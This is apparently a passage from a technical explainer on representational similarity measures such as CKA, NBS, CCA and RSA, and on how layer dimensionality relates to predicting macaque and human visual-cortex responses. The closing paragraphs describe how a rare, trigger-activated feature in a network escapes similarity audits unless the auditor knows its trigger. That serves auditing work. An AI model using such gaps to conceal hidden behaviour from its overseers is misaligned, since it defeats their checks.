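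The proof covers lossless reconstruction, and near-perfect scores don't have the same guarantee. The practical score is the share of one layer's variance that a map from the other layer can reproduce, in whichever direction is worse. Suppose the hard feature explains 5 percent of the variance in the easy-and-hard network's last hidden layer, and someone removes that variance. The original and altered layers score 0.95, but a linear readout of the altered layer can do no better than guess the hard feature. High scores were more reliable in the experiments, probably because the networks were image classifiers and class differences tend to have high variance.

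Weighting by variance was a choice here too. It follows from treating errors of a given size as equally serious in every direction. Measuring each component's errors relative to its own spread would instead weight all components equally, and with linear maps the score would become mean squared CCA.

For the family of rotations combined with rescaling, the share of variance reproduced is exactly $\mathrm{NBS}^2$. Almudévar and Ortega found that among fully connected networks, this score, estimated with approximate rotations, accounted for 94 percent of the variation in linear CKA, 91 percent in RSA and 65 percent in SVCCA. The close relationship between CKA and $\mathrm{NBS}^2$ in these networks isn't mathematically necessary, since the two layers that share their first ten patterns have a CKA of 0.94 but an $\mathrm{NBS}^2$ of 0.15. The study didn't include Transformers or language models.

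### Dimensionality and predictions of visual cortex

Brain recordings provide a test that doesn't depend on any network's own task. Elmoznino and Bonner computed the participation ratio of 568 layers from 46 convolutional networks, mostly ResNets, using 10,000 photographs. They averaged each channel over all image positions before computing the ratio, so it measures the variety of visual features and not their spatial arrangement. They then used each layer to predict the responses of 168 recording sites in the inferior temporal cortex (IT) of macaques to 3,200 images.

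Layers with a higher participation ratio predicted the responses better. The relationship held among layers at the same depth, and within untrained, label-trained and self-supervised networks separately. Results were similar with human MRI data and with RSA, which involves no fitting. The exception was monkey V1, where the images were simple synthetic textures. The eigenspectra of many of the best-performing layers approached a power law with an exponent of 1.

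Activations from layers with a higher participation ratio also worked better for learning new categories. For each of 50 unfamiliar categories, Elmoznino and Bonner averaged the activations for 50 images, then assigned new images to the category with the nearest average. In layers with a higher participation ratio, images tended to lie closer to their category's average along the line between that average and another category's.

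These findings suggest that components beyond the first few contain useful information. They don't suggest that variance is irrelevant, because the networks did better when those components had more variance. This may be partly because the prediction method, partial least squares with 25 components, favors high-variance directions and would make poor use of low-variance ones.

Colin Conwell and colleagues, however, found that across a varied set of trained networks, dimensionality did not correlate with how well a network predicts brain activity. Elmoznino and Bonner reply that the participation ratio is hard to compare between convolutional networks and Transformers, and that Conwell's version of it combined spatial variation with variation between features. When they combined the two themselves, they found a weaker relationship.

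*A Spectral Theory of Neural Prediction and Alignment* (2023) raises a more basic objection, that the participation ratio alone shouldn't determine the error of a linear prediction, because the error depends on both the eigenvalues and how well the eigenvectors line up with the brain's responses. In its datasets, the participation ratio didn't correlate well with the error, and in many cases alignment was the main reason one model did better than another. Elmoznino and Bonner's own simulations predict a strong effect of dimensionality only if models differ greatly in dimensionality and already have some alignment with the brain. Both results can therefore be right for the models each group tested.

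A high prediction score is also weaker evidence about a network's function than its use in ranking models suggests. *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026) alters image networks to control how well their features predict the same IT recordings, while holding the networks' outputs fixed. One network's score on Brain-Score, a standard set of benchmarks for such predictions, could range from 0.618 to 0.719. That range of 0.101 is wider than the 0.075 gap between the best and worst trained models in the comparison.

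Lampinen and colleagues suggest that models with different designs may predict brain activity about equally well because the simplest features dominate all of them. They also question the usual ceiling for prediction scores, which is how well one animal's or person's brain activity predicts another's. If two brains compute a hard feature in different ways, the activity that encodes it in one won't predict the activity in the other and will count as noise. A model could then reach the ceiling without containing the feature.

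### Choosing a weighting for the question

Variance weighting is suited to comparing coarse geometry, such as whether two networks separate the same broad groups of inputs by similar relative distances. CKA and centered RSA measure this directly. A single dominant component may still cause a low score, so it helps to look at the spectrum as well. If only the nearest neighbors matter, a measure such as Jaccard similarity is a better fit.

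When representations are transferred through a linear readout, a similarity measure should weight components by how much the readout can use them. With few examples or a heavy penalty on the readout's weights, low-variance components will contribute little, and CKA's weighting is reasonable. With plenty of data and long training, the readout can use components that CKA almost ignores, so a weighting closer to that of CCA is more appropriate. Canonical ridge and GULP cover the cases in between. When the task is known, training a readout on each representation and comparing the readouts' outputs on new inputs makes more sense than averaging over random tasks.

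Rare features are harder for an auditor to detect. Suppose a layer has 1,000 components with a power-law exponent of 1, and one in 1,000 inputs triggers a feature that moves the activations in a new direction by the typical distance of an activation from the center. A second layer is identical except that it lacks the feature. On ordinary inputs, CKA between the two layers is 0.99998 and NBS is 0.9995. A random sample of 1,000 inputs has a 37 percent chance of containing no example of the feature, in which case no measure could detect the difference.

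Changing the inputs helps more here than changing the measure. If half of the test inputs trigger the feature, CKA falls to 0.57 and NBS to 0.89. But to assemble such a set, the auditor has to know what triggers the feature, and could then train a probe for it or remove it and watch how the network behaves. For unknown features, Lampinen and colleagues recommend first describing the network's behavior as completely as possible, over a wide range of conditions, and then checking whether the components found so far account for all of it. This would quickly reveal that the leading components in the network with two outputs explain only one of them, but nobody has a complete list of a language model's behaviors to check against.
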